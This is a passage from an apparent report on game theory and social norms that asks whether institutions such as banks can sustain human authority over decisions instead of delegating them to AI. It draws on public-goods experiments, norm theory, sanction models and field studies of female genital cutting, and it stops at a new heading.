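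The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. Each player earned 32 tokens if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. A player who gave nothing earned 12 more than if she had given all 20, whatever the others did, so in the terms used here g was 12. The game began only after every student had correctly answered ten questions about these incentives.

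One part of the experiment measured preferences. Each student filled in a table saying how much she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The researchers then picked one member of each group at random and applied her table for real money, so she had a reason to fill it in truthfully. The students fell into these groups:

- 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more.
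- 23 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing in any case.
- 12 per cent raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then lowered them.
- 10 per cent fitted no clear pattern.

In the other part, the same students played ten rounds, with the groups reshuffled each time, and also guessed what the others would contribute. Contributions averaged about 8 tokens at first and fell in all six sessions. The fitted trend is a drop of 0.64 tokens per round, to about 2 tokens by the tenth.

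Conditional cooperators mattered more to the decline than free riders did, because most of them only partly matched what others gave. Across all the students, the tables averaged roughly 1 token plus 0.43 tokens for each token the others gave. If everyone followed that average and expected the others to repeat what they had just done, contributions would fall from 8 to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. The actual decline was slower because the students revised their expectations gradually, giving somewhat more weight to their previous guess than to what they had just seen.

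Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the possible causes. When simulated players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8, which rules out growing pessimism as the source of the decline. When the players followed the preferences the students had stated, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Contributions still fell when every player had the same average preferences, so that there were no pure free riders. The mixture of types made a difference only in the last rounds.

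The students had not simply learned that giving nothing pays, either. According to Fischbacher and Gächter, the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that players whose cooperation had decayed began to cooperate again when he restarted the game. People who had just learned the profitable strategy would have had no reason to do that.

Conditional cooperators respond to what others do, but a group of them has a tipping point only if that response is strong enough. Somewhere along the scale, players would have to add more than one token of their own when the others added one, so that a small rise in contributions led to larger ones. The average student added less than half a token. With that response, contributions settle at about 1.7 tokens whether they begin at 8 or at 20.

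This result is discouraging for a norm that rests on goodwill. Bank managers might sincerely want to keep human review as long as their rivals do, but each allow their officers slightly less time per file than they believe the rivals allow. Review times would then shrink every year until the officers were merely signing, even though few of the managers wanted nominal oversight. The analogy is limited because the students played anonymously for about 35 francs each, while a bank answers to shareholders and meets the same competitors for decades. Punishment and repeated play can both halt this kind of decay, but the experiment had no punishment and was designed to minimise the effects of repeated play.

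### What a committed minority of keepers achieves

In the naming experiment, a quarter of the group could overturn a convention by refusing to give way. Some institutions, such as a credit union whose members insist on speaking to a person, might be equally stubborn about human authority. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) worked out what such actors, which they call "willed" agents, can achieve in different games. A willed agent picks a goal and then pursues it without weighing the costs and benefits again.

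In their equations, a fixed share of a very large population always cooperates, and there may be another fixed share that always defects. Everyone else moves towards whichever choice pays more. Let n be the share committed to keeping human authority. The total share of people who keep it can't fall below n.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the minority achieves only this floor, because everyone else delegates and x settles at n. With b = 2, g = 1 and a fifth of actors committed, each keeper earns 0.4 and each delegator 1.4. Without committed keepers, everyone would delegate and earn 1. The minority therefore raises each delegator's payoff by 0.4, while each of its own members earns 0.6 less. Committed keepers earn more than they would under universal delegation only if they make up more than half of the population.

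The floor also depends on the committed actors surviving. Huang and colleagues hold the number of these actors fixed, but acknowledge that they might not last, given the cost of commitment. If competition bankrupts the credit union, n shrinks.

The same minority has far more influence in a trust dilemma, because cooperating is the better choice once enough others cooperate. With g = 1 and s = 2, as in the earlier example, the tipping point is one half. If just over half of the actors are committed keepers, everyone who weighs the pros and cons joins them, and x rises until only committed delegators, if there are any, still delegate. If more than half are committed delegators, the tipping point is out of reach and the rest delegate too.

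When the tipping point is within reach but there are too few committed keepers to get there on their own, they can still make crossing it more likely. People make mistakes and experiment, so x fluctuates, and a series of chance changes can push it past one half. Huang and colleagues show that the expected wait for such a series shrinks exponentially as the committed share grows. In this example the exponent is proportional to (½ − n)², so raising n from zero to a fifth reduces the exponent by nearly two thirds.

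Other simulations had agents hunt on a grid, where catching a stag required several hunters at once. When a hunt needed five or six agents, each additional stubbornly committed agent raised the group's payoff. When it needed seven or more, a few committed agents made no difference, but a larger number helped. When it needed only two, committed agents lowered the payoff, because flexible agents were already doing well. The most committed agents usually earned less than the others. All these simulations were stag hunts, so only the equations support the result for the prisoner's dilemma.

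### Opinions that change the game

A model in *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) appears to contradict this result. It starts from a public-goods game in which everyone ends up defecting, from any starting point, if each player chooses the action with the highest payoff. When every player is given an opinion as well as an action, a committed minority can lead the whole population to cooperate.

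Davidson, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas*, set out how this works. Applied to human authority, each actor chooses whether to keep or delegate and also holds an opinion between 0 (fully for delegating) and 1 (fully for keeping). Her payoff has three parts:

- She receives the payoff of the original game, in which delegating gains her g whatever others do.
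- She loses β/2 times the average squared distance between her opinion and the opinions of the people she listens to.
- She loses λ/2 times the squared distance between her own opinion and her own action, which counts as 1 if she keeps and 0 if she delegates.

Whichever action she takes, her best opinion is a compromise between what others think and what she herself does. Once she has made that compromise, her net gain from delegating is

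D = g + C(½ − Y)

where Y is the average opinion around her and C stands for βλ/(β + λ). This has the same form as the net gain for a convention, g + k(1 − 2x), with C/2 in place of k and opinions in place of actions. It has a tipping point at Y = ½ + g/C, provided that C is more than twice g.

The result depends on the added assumption that people dislike both disagreeing with their peers and acting against their own opinion, and it needs both dislikes. If β is zero, an actor can delegate and adopt whatever opinion suits her. If λ is zero, she can share the popular opinion that humans should decide and delegate anyway. In either case C is zero, and D equals g again. In Huang and colleagues' model, the actors who weigh advantages and disadvantages care only about the game's payoffs, so the minority cannot make delegation less attractive to them.

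In 1980, Dawes distinguished payoffs from utilities. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it, because they care about more than the money. A situation can therefore be a dilemma in its payoffs but not in the utilities of the people involved. In the opinion model, the minority moves a population whose monetary payoffs still form a dilemma but whose full preferences form a coordination game.

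Suppose g = 1, β = 30 and λ = 6, so that C is 5 and the tipping point is an average opinion of 0.7. Everyone listens equally to everyone else, and at first everybody delegates and favours delegating. Then 30 per cent become committed keepers who also argue for human authority. If all the others revise at the same time, the average opinion rises from 0.30 to 0.48, then 0.58, and passes 0.70 after six rounds. Someone tracking only policies would see the share of keepers stay at 30 per cent during those rounds and then jump to 100 per cent at the next revision. If only 25 per cent had committed, the average opinion would have stalled at 0.67 and the others would have kept delegating.

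With the same numbers, the norm is much easier to destroy than to build. If everyone starts out keeping human authority and favouring it, committed delegators who argue for automation need to make up only about 7 per cent of the population to end the norm, because individuals gain by delegating.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect with two simulations on a network of real contacts in a Malawian village. Without a committed minority, the population settled into separate clusters of cooperators and defectors. When the 15 most central members cooperated permanently and voiced full support for it, everyone came to cooperate. Ye and colleagues point out that these 15 would have had no effect if they had cooperated without voicing support, because other players' decisions in this model depend on opinions, not actions. By that logic, a credit union that keeps its loan officers but doesn't voice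 support for doing so would not persuade others to keep theirs.

These are two runs of a model with chosen parameters, and Ye and colleagues say analysis of this case has been limited so far. The Zurich experiment can't show whether the opinion effect is strong enough in practice, because its players sat in separate cubicles and couldn't exchange opinions. Scale is also a problem for banks, because managers bear the discomfort of disagreement and inconsistency while most of the savings from delegation go to shareholders. The norm holds only if C/2 exceeds g, so the same convictions may no longer be enough as AI systems become cheaper and g rises.

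## How sanctions and expectations turn a dilemma into a coordination game

A bank that would save money by dismissing its loan officers, whatever its rivals did, may still keep them if other people expect it to and would punish it otherwise. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) bases a theory of social norms on such expectations and argues that a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If she is right, a costly restraint can tip as a convention does.

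### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

Bicchieri, a philosopher, uses "social norm" only for rules that govern mixed-motive situations, in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it as long as they hold two beliefs:

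- Enough others follow the rule. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- Enough others expect them to follow it, and might punish them if they don't. This is a normative expectation.

A preference that depends on such beliefs is a conditional preference. People can have one because they fear punishment, want to please others, or find the expectation reasonable. Fear and the wish to please have little effect in a large group where nobody can tell who did what. Bicchieri concludes that a norm survives in such a group only if a critical number of people accept others' expectations as legitimate.

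By this definition a norm, unlike a convention, can exist while nobody follows it. For example, every bank manager might prefer to keep human review if other banks did, but automate because she believes they don't.

People can also avoid the situations that a norm covers. Bicchieri recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whose customs obliged them to share food and return favours. They hunted alone and in secret, and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help. Institutions can similarly avoid a norm by reclassifying a decision, as lenders could have done if the European court had treated credit scoring as only preparation for a decision.

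Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, shows how Bicchieri's theory changes a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bicchieri proposed a formula for the change. When one player breaks the norm and the other follows it, each player's payoff falls by the loss that the breach caused, multiplied by the weight that this player gives to the norm. If A delegates while B keeps, B gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. With a weight of 1 for both players, A's 5 becomes 2 and B's 0 becomes −3:

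| | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by keeping if B keeps (3 against 2) and by delegating if B delegates (1 against −3), so the game is a trust dilemma. Only the players' preferences have changed; the money at stake is the same as before.

The change is too small if the players give the norm a weight below two thirds. A player then still does better by delegating when the other keeps, so the dilemma remains. Even with a weight of 1, A should keep only if she thinks B is at least 80 per cent likely to do so, because she loses so much if she is the only one to keep. With a weight of 2, the threshold falls to 64 per cent.

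Bicchieri also allows for people whom the norm does not motivate. A norm follower therefore has to judge how likely it is that the other person follows the norm too. She cooperates if the probability is high enough, but lowers her estimate after meeting a defector and may start defecting herself. Bicchieri uses this to explain why cooperation decays in repeated laboratory games. Fischbacher and Gächter traced the decay mainly to people only partly matching others' contributions.

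### The objection that norms are not conventions

Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, argue that it is a mistake to treat norms as a kind of convention. For them a convention is a regularity in behaviour that people want to follow if others do. A norm is a principle that a significant proportion of a group accepts, where accepting it involves a readiness to criticise those who break it and to regard such criticism as fair. They separate the two with invented cases:

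- Friends meet for lunch at the same inn every Friday, and all of them would hate to feel obliged to come. They have a convention without a norm.
- Nearly everyone in a country believes that nobody should urinate in a public swimming pool, and many people secretly do it. The norm exists although behaviour does not conform to it.
- Everyone on a beach accepts that nobody should go naked, yet each person would prefer to, even if all the others stayed covered.

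The swimming pool resembles an industry with nominal oversight. Bank managers could all sincerely believe that a human should decide on loans, and condemn any bank caught doing otherwise, while their own officers sign files they haven't read.

Bicchieri can accept much of this. She also holds that a social norm can exist without compliance, and that it never solves a situation that was a coordination game to begin with. Southwood and Eriksson acknowledge that she does not reduce norms to conventions. She claims that when people follow a norm, it has changed their preferences so that following it is each person's best response to others who follow it.

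The beach is a harder case for Bicchieri. Southwood and Eriksson consider the reply that people dislike disapproval and so will want to comply with a norm that others accept. They answer that other desires can still outweigh this one. In the model with k = 0, general acceptance of a norm may make the sanction s positive, but the dilemma becomes a coordination game only if s is larger than g. Bicchieri's definition covers only people who on balance prefer to comply, whereas Southwood and Eriksson's also covers those who accept the rule and would still break it. A survey in which every bank manager endorsed human authority would therefore show that the norm exists in Southwood and Eriksson's sense, but not that the managers are in a coordination game.

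Lahno raises a different objection, that Bicchieri's normative expectations are really factual beliefs about what other people think. He also argues that once her theory has translated motives into preferences, it can no longer distinguish fear of punishment from a sense of obligation. The distinction matters for forecasts because a manager who keeps human review for fear of exposure will stop when exposure becomes unlikely, while one who feels obliged may continue.

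### A sanction that weakens as people leave

The simple model shows when a norm that rests on sanctions gives way. Suppose nobody benefits from matching others, so k = 0, and the sanction on a lone delegator is 4. The net gain from delegating is

D(x) = g − 4x

and the tipping point is x* = g/4.

| Private gain g | Tipping point x* | Share of delegators at which the norm gives way |
|---|---|---|
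| 1 | 0.25 | three quarters |
| 2 | 0.5 | one half |
| 3 | 0.75 | one quarter |
| 3.9 | 0.975 | one in forty |
| above 4 | none | it collapses from full compliance |

Suppose g is 3 and every bank keeps its loan officers. A bank that delegates alone saves 3 but loses 4 in business and goodwill, so none delegates. If AI systems then improve and g rises to 4.2, the first bank to delegate gains 0.2. Each bank that delegates slightly weakens the sanction on the next, and once half have done so, delegating pays 2.2 more than keeping loan officers. The gain from delegating grows as more banks do it, whereas in the pure dilemma it was constant, so the last banks that still employ loan officers have the strongest incentive to delegate.

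If g later falls back to 3, the norm does not recover, even though it held at the same gain before. With every bank delegating, D(0) = g = 3, so a bank that rehired its officers would lose 3 and avoid no sanction, because nobody imposes one any more. Universal delegation is stable whenever g is positive. These banks return to the norm as soon as g is negative, whereas the insurers' threshold was −3.

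Harsher disapproval does not help once everyone has delegated, because the sanction at x = 0 is zero whether s is 4 or 40. At g = 3, raising s from 4 to 40 would only reduce the share of banks that must return together from 75 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

An outside enforcer can restore the norm because its penalty doesn't depend on how many banks comply. Suppose g = 3 and a government adds a fine of 3.5 for delegating, so D(x) = 3 − 3.5 − 4x. Even the first bank to stop delegating now gains 0.5, and the rest follow. If the government then repeals the fine, D(1) = 3 − 4 = −1, so disapproval alone is enough to sustain the norm. A temporary law can therefore have a lasting effect if the banks and their customers resume punishing delegators while it is in force. If the fine is larger than g and stays in place, there is no tipping point, because each bank does better by keeping human authority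 whatever the others do.

The economist George Akerlof modelled a similar sanction in 1980. According to *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024), anyone who breaks a norm in his model loses reputation in proportion to the share of people who support it, and those who believe in the norm also suffer from acting against their belief. Akerlof concluded that norms can persist even if they lower people's income, and that some people follow a norm they disagree with. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) relays his example of an employer who could hire cheaper workers but whose existing staff won't train them, because helping to undercut wages would damage their reputation. For the same reason, loan officers could refuse to help an AI system learn their job.

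In Akerlof's model the sanction depends on how many people believe in the norm, while in the simple model it depends on how many still follow it. This difference can determine whether the norm returns after a collapse. Suppose that every bank has delegated at g = 3, but 80 per cent of people in the industry still believe that humans should decide and choose whom to deal with accordingly. With s = 4, a delegator loses 3.2 from the sanction, more than the 3 it gains, so banks start rehiring. If belief in the norm fades to 70 per cent, the loss is 2.8 and they do not. Human authority might therefore be able to return without coordination, but only for a limited period after the collapse, while enough people still remember the old practice and disapprove of the new one.

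Sanctions can also reinforce a convention. Bicchieri notes that people start to blame those who break a convention when the breach harms others, as when someone drives on the wrong side of the road. If the insurers with g = 1 and k = 3 also punished delegators with s = 4, their tipping point would fall from two thirds to two fifths, so the norm would survive until 60 per cent had delegated.

### Delegation that nobody notices

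A sanction works only if someone notices the offence. If others notice delegation with probability q, a delegator can expect a penalty of qs instead of s, and the tipping point becomes

x* = g/(qs)

With g = 1 and s = 4, the norm survives until three quarters of banks delegate if all delegation is detected. If only half is detected, the norm collapses once half of the banks delegate. If a quarter or less is detected, a bank loses nothing by delegating even when all the others keep their officers. With g = 3, the norm can hold only if more than 75 per cent of delegation is detected.

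Nominal oversight reduces q because outsiders mistake it for real review. As more banks adopt nominal oversight, the norm can lose its entire margin of safety even if the price of AI systems, the severity of public disapproval and the published compliance figures do not change. Evidence on how common nominal oversight is appears in the discussion of what organisations gain and lose.

Concealment also makes people overestimate how many banks keep human authority, so publishing the true share could destroy the norm unless the delegators are also named. Suppose that 60 per cent of banks keep human authority and half of the delegators go unnoticed. Outsiders then count 80 per cent as keepers. Let g be 1.5 and s be 4. A manager who believes the 80 per cent figure expects a penalty of ½ × 4 × 0.8 = 1.6 for delegating, which exceeds g, so she keeps her officers. If an auditor publishes the true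 figure without naming any bank, the penalty she expects drops to 1.2, which is less than g, and she delegates. If the auditor names the delegators and will continue to do so, q rises to 1, the expected penalty is 2.4 and she keeps her officers.

Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody observes compliance directly, but may decay very quickly once people learn how common breaches are. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people contribute to a public good partly to look public-spirited. When observers find it harder to infer someone's character from her actions, the stigma of not contributing may shrink. A bank could exploit this by blaming its cursory review on a staff shortage or the terms of a software contract.

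### Retaliation between partners who meet again

Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach by withdrawing their own cooperation. Lahno explains this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance decides after each round whether there will be another. The example here uses the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 75 per cent chance of another round, which means a relationship lasts four rounds on average.

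Suppose each player follows one of two strategies. A retaliator keeps human authority until the other player delegates, and delegates from then on. A permanent delegator delegates in every round. Two retaliators each earn 3 in each of four expected rounds, for a total of 12. When a permanent delegator meets a retaliator, the delegator earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the three expected rounds that follow, for a total of 8. The retaliator earns 0 in the first round and a total of 3 over the rest. Two permanent delegators earn a total of 4 each.

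| | B retaliates | B always delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A retaliates** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always delegates** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

The repeated game is a trust dilemma, in which the best reply to a retaliator is to retaliate and the best reply to a permanent delegator is to delegate permanently. If members of a population are paired at random and 20 per cent of them are retaliators, both types have an expected payoff of 4.8. Retaliators do better and increase their share when they start above 20 per cent, but do worse and die out when they start below it.

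The tipping point depends heavily on how long relationships last. It falls to about 6 per cent if the chance of another round is 90 per cent, and rises to 50 per cent if that chance is 60 per cent. If the chance of another round is below 50 per cent, delegating is the better choice even against a retaliator, and the dilemma returns. These figures do not account for mistakes. A retaliator who wrongly believed that her partner had delegated would end their cooperation for good. This is a real danger where outsiders struggle to tell review from rubber-stamping.

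Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Lahno points out that a repeated dilemma usually has an enormous number of equilibria, ranging from fully cooperative to not cooperative at all. In his account, players rely on a social norm to know which equilibrium to expect.

Retaliation works less well in large anonymous groups. A player can retaliate only if she knows who delegated and meets that player again. In the example, with a 75 per cent chance of another round, cooperation fails if more than a third of later rounds are with a stranger who knows nothing of the past. Retaliation in a group also harms players who did not delegate. If a bank dismisses its loan officers because one rival did so, it harms the lenders that kept theirs.

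Conditional restraint is also harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose one actor in ten always delegates, and the rest keep human authority only while everyone in their group does. In a pair, a conditional keeper has a 90 per cent chance of having a partner who keeps it too. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others keep it is 39 per cent, and in a group of fifty the chance that all the others do is about 0.6 per cent. Keepers could agree to tolerate a few delegators, but then each keeper would prefer to be one of those few. Bicchieri makes a similar point about the stag hunt, where a larger party is more likely to include someone who leaves to chase a hare. This may be why conditional pledges among a handful of AI companies look more promising than the same pledges would among thousands of lenders.

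### Who pays to punish

A group can avoid these problems by punishing only those who break the norm, but punishing them also burdens the punisher. A customer who leaves a bank because it automated her loan decision has to find another lender, and a bank that refuses to deal with a rival that delegates decisions to AI gives up profitable business. People who care only about their own earnings would not punish a stranger they will never meet again.

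Many people do punish, however. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who turns down 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept. Lahno reports that in experiments, proposers usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders reject much smaller offers.

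Competition can remove this power. When several responders compete for the same offer, one who rejects it no longer punishes the proposer, because someone else accepts. Lahno notes that concerns about fairness stop affecting behaviour in such markets, both in a leading model and in the experiments. Customers who object to automated lending may be in the same position, since a borrower who walks away costs the bank little if the next one is content with a quick decision.

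In some public-goods games like the one in Zurich, researchers also let each player punish another by spending some of her earnings to reduce the other's. This raises contributions in groups of four, five or ten. The economist Jeffrey Carpenter compared groups of five and ten in 2007 and found that punishment worked in both, but contributions could fall when players could monitor fewer of the others. This matches the effect of a lower q in the model. Individual punishment is much less certain to work in groups of thousands.

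Punishment is harder to sustain in larger groups because it is itself a public good. A bank that keeps its officers and shuns delegators bears the cost of both the officers and the lost business, while a bank that keeps its officers but still trades with everyone avoids the second cost and gets the same protection. Let y be the share of actors who both keep human authority and punish. A delegator then loses sy, and the norm holds only if y is greater than g/s. With g = 1 and s = 4, more than a quarter of the actors must do both.

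While everyone complies, nobody has to punish anyone, so willing punishers earn the same as everyone else. Their share can therefore drift down unnoticed, and a norm that has gone untested for a long time may be weaker than its record suggests. Suppose the share falls from 100 to 30 per cent over some years in which every bank keeps its loan officers. The norm is still safe at g = 1. If g then rises to 1.5, the norm needs 37.5 per cent and collapses, even though every bank had been complying. With the original share of punishers, it would have held until g reached 4.

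Groups can reduce this problem by paying a central body to punish on everyone's behalf, as taxpayers fund a regulator, but they first have to agree to set one up.

### Groups that could choose their game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people will choose a game with a tipping point over a prisoner's dilemma. They had in mind international agreements, such as those on pollution, where countries negotiate the rules before deciding how much to contribute.

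In two experiments, players of a two-person dilemma could vote for a fine. In the first (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), the fine fell on a player who defected while the other cooperated, which made mutual cooperation an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. In the second (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2013), the fine lowered every payoff, but it lowered the payoffs from defecting more, so cooperating became the best choice whatever the other player did. About half of the players voted for the fine in each experiment, and the groups that adopted it earned more. When players in the second experiment could vote again before each of five rounds, only two of twenty groups were still playing the dilemma at the end. The fine was automatic in both experiments, so no player had to pay to punish another.

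Barrett and Dannenberg made the choice harder. Their players, in groups of five, each had one red card and one black card. Handing in the red card contributed to a public good. At the start of each of four phases, the group chose which game to play by simple majority vote, then played it for five rounds. Everyone saw how each member had voted and, after each round, who had contributed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each red card paid 2 to every member of the group, but a player who handed one in gave up 5. In the tipping game, only players who contributed received the 2 for each red card. Barrett and Dannenberg used two versions of the tipping game with different groups. In the costly version, contributors also paid an extra 2. A player's payoff depended on how many of the other four contributed:

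| Others who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: hold back | Tipping game: contribute | Costly tipping game: contribute | Either tipping game: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the dilemma, a player always earns 3 more by holding back than by contributing. In the cheaper tipping game, contributing earns more once at least two others contribute, and full contribution yields 10 each, the same as in the dilemma. In the costly tipping game, at least three others must contribute before contributing earns more, and full contribution yields 8 each, so a group that chooses this game gives up any chance of earning 10 each. The costly game is also riskier, because a player who expects two of the other four to contribute would get 4 by joining them and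 5 by holding back.

Every group that chose a tipping game reached full contributions. All the groups quickly switched to the cheaper version when it was the alternative, but only half switched to the costly version, and the rest kept voting for the dilemma. The groups that stayed had cooperated more in the dilemma than those that left, and this partial success made them less willing to change. They still earned less than the groups that switched. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), the journal version, also reports that many groups persistently chose the dilemma and did worse.

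The payoffs show how large their mistake was. Players in the dilemma earn an average of 5 plus 1 for each group member who contributes. To match the 8 that players reliably earned in the costly tipping game, an average of three of the five members would have had to contribute in every round. People may have stayed because they compared the 8 with the 10 they hoped for, rather than, more realistically, with what their group had been earning.

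The tipping games work by exclusion. If only keepers receive the shared benefit bx, it no longer cancels out, and the net gain from delegating becomes

D(x) = g − bx

This is the same as a sanction with s = b, and no individual has to give anything up to punish others. Banks could create such a game by sharing something of value, perhaps a register of known fraud, only with lenders that keep real human review. This might cost more than a simple promise by each bank to keep its loan officers. The experiment suggests that some industries would reject the arrangement for that reason, especially those where voluntary restraint was working tolerably well.

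Two features of the laboratory made coordination easier than it would be for banks. Players could infer from the public votes who was likely to contribute, since someone who expects the tipping game to fail has little reason to vote for it. Players also could not pass off a black card as a red one, whereas a bank with nominal oversight could pose as a keeper and collect the benefit.

Exclusion can also fail when it affects more than the problem it was meant to solve. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studied agreements that tie cooperation on a public good, such as climate protection, to cooperation on trade. It found that the link creates a coordination game at best, and players cannot rely on reaching the better equilibrium. In the experiment, the link helped in some conditions and did harm in others, depending on how much the players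 stood to gain from trade.

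## How to tell a convention from a costly norm in observed behaviour

Suppose every bank in a country keeps its loan officers instead of replacing them with AI. The banks may gain by matching one another, they may fear a sanction, or AI systems may not yet save them money. These explanations lead to different forecasts, but all of them fit the banks' behaviour.

Development agencies have faced this problem with female genital cutting. Many treated the practice as a convention and designed programmes to get enough families to abandon it that the rest would follow. Researchers later checked whether families behave as they would if the practice were a convention.

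### Cutting as a marriage convention

The World Health Organization defines female genital cutting as any procedure that removes or injures part of a female's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no documented health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death. The political scientist Gerry Mackie proposed in 1996 that parents still have their daughters cut because an uncut daughter may not find a husband as long as other families expect brides to be cut.

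Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, set out a simple version of this account. Families who cut their daughters demand cut wives for their sons, and families who don't cut demand uncut wives. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both have the same practice. Let k be the value of a successful marriage to a family, and g the harm and expense it avoids by not cutting, with k larger than g. If a share x of families cut, a cutting family can expect kx − g and a non-cutting family k(1 − x). The net gain from not cutting is

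D(x) = g + k(1 − 2x)

The insurers' equation also applies here, so the tipping point is x* = (g + k)/2k, the general formula with s = 0. With g = 1 and k = 3, each family earns 2 if all cut, 3 if all stop, and nothing if it alone stops. Once more than a third have stopped, the others gain by stopping too.

Programmes based on this model try to bring about that first step. Development workers persuade families in a community to give up cutting, and when they think enough have agreed, they hold a festival where those families publicly declare their decision. The remaining families should then realise that uncut daughters can marry. According to Efferson and colleagues, agencies spend millions of dollars a year on such programmes, although nobody had clearly shown that cutting follows the pattern of a coordination game. Parents who cut because they think their religion demands it may carry on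 however many neighbours stop.

### Forty-five communities in Sudan

In the marriage model, a mix of families that cut and families that don't is unstable, so nearly all or nearly none of the families in each intermarrying group should end up cutting. Researchers who rank communities by cutting rate should therefore find a gap between the low rates and the high ones.

Efferson and colleagues looked for this gap in 2013 among about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there usually cut a girl during the summer before she starts school, or earlier, and almost always put henna on her feet when they do. Young girls wear henna at no other time, and traces stay on their toenails for several weeks, so photographers took pictures of the girls' feet. Doctors doing the routine school medical also asked each girl whether she had been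 "purified", the usual local word for cutting, and when. The researchers avoided relying on parents' answers because parents may misreport cutting to anyone they suspect of having an agenda.

One community had an estimated rate of 100 per cent, and the other 44 were spread through the middle of the range with no gap. The researchers then fitted three statistical models to the data and scored them with AICc, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower score is better.

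| Model | Assumption about communities | Parameters | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | All have the same cutting rate | 1 | 433.6 |
| Coordination | Some have a high rate and the rest a low one | 3 | 320.1 |
| Heterogeneous | Rates vary continuously | 44 | 269.8 |

The heterogeneous model scored much better, even after the penalty for its 44 parameters. Converting these scores into weights of evidence in the usual way gives the coordination model less than one part in 80 billion of the total weight.

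However, a community may contain more than one marriage pool, meaning a set of families who marry among themselves. If 60 per cent of a village belongs to a pool in which everyone cuts, and the rest to a pool in which nobody does, the village's cutting rate is 60 per cent even though both pools have coordinated perfectly. Efferson and colleagues raised this objection themselves and answered it in two ways.

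Researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practice. In every community, some said yes and some said no. The researchers then extended the marriage model so that families could choose whether to insist on a match and sort themselves into separate pools. They found no conditions under which cutting and non-cutting families would form a stable mixture within a community.

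They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily a person links drawings of cut or uncut girls with positive or negative words. Scores run from −2 to 2, and positive scores favour uncut girls. The scores had a single peak, with an average of 0.058. If each family lived under one of two opposed norms, there should have been two peaks, because most people would lean clearly one way or the other. The test did measure something relevant, since communities with higher cutting rates had more favourable attitudes to cutting on average (a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.49).

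The attitude scores seem weaker evidence than the cutting rates. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores would also produce a single peak if their averages were less than two standard deviations apart, which could easily happen with a noisy test. People can also follow a convention they dislike, as the students in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment did when they kept choosing blue. But neither point explains why the cutting rates show no gap.

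Efferson and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that families who cut their daughters are collectively trapped in the practice, because in Gezira these families often live next door to families who don't cut. They don't claim that marriage prospects are irrelevant to every family.

### Clusters in Senegambia

Evidence from West Africa suggests otherwise. In *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020) surveyed 1,220 mothers of daughters in Senegal and The Gambia, after fieldworkers had lived in the study areas for nine months. Cutting rates clustered at high and low levels, but women's answers reflected two separate concerns, the practice's social advantages and its harm to health. Cut and uncut women weighed these differently.

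Ethnic groups with different traditions often live in the same place in Senegambia. People mix and marry across ethnic lines, but many spend more time with their own group, and Wander and Shell-Duncan argue that cut women there actively exclude uncut women from their social networks. One family may therefore lose a lot socially by not cutting while its neighbours lose almost nothing, so two norms can persist side by side in a village with a moderate overall rate of cutting.

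The result of such a test therefore depends on how researchers group people. *Trends in female genital mutilation (FGM) among Senegalese women and their daughters* reports that 24.2 per cent of women in Senegal had undergone cutting in 2015 and 20.1 per cent in 2023. A country where a quarter of villages cut every girl and the rest cut none would have roughly the same national rate as one where every village cut about a quarter of its girls.

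### What one person's threshold can do

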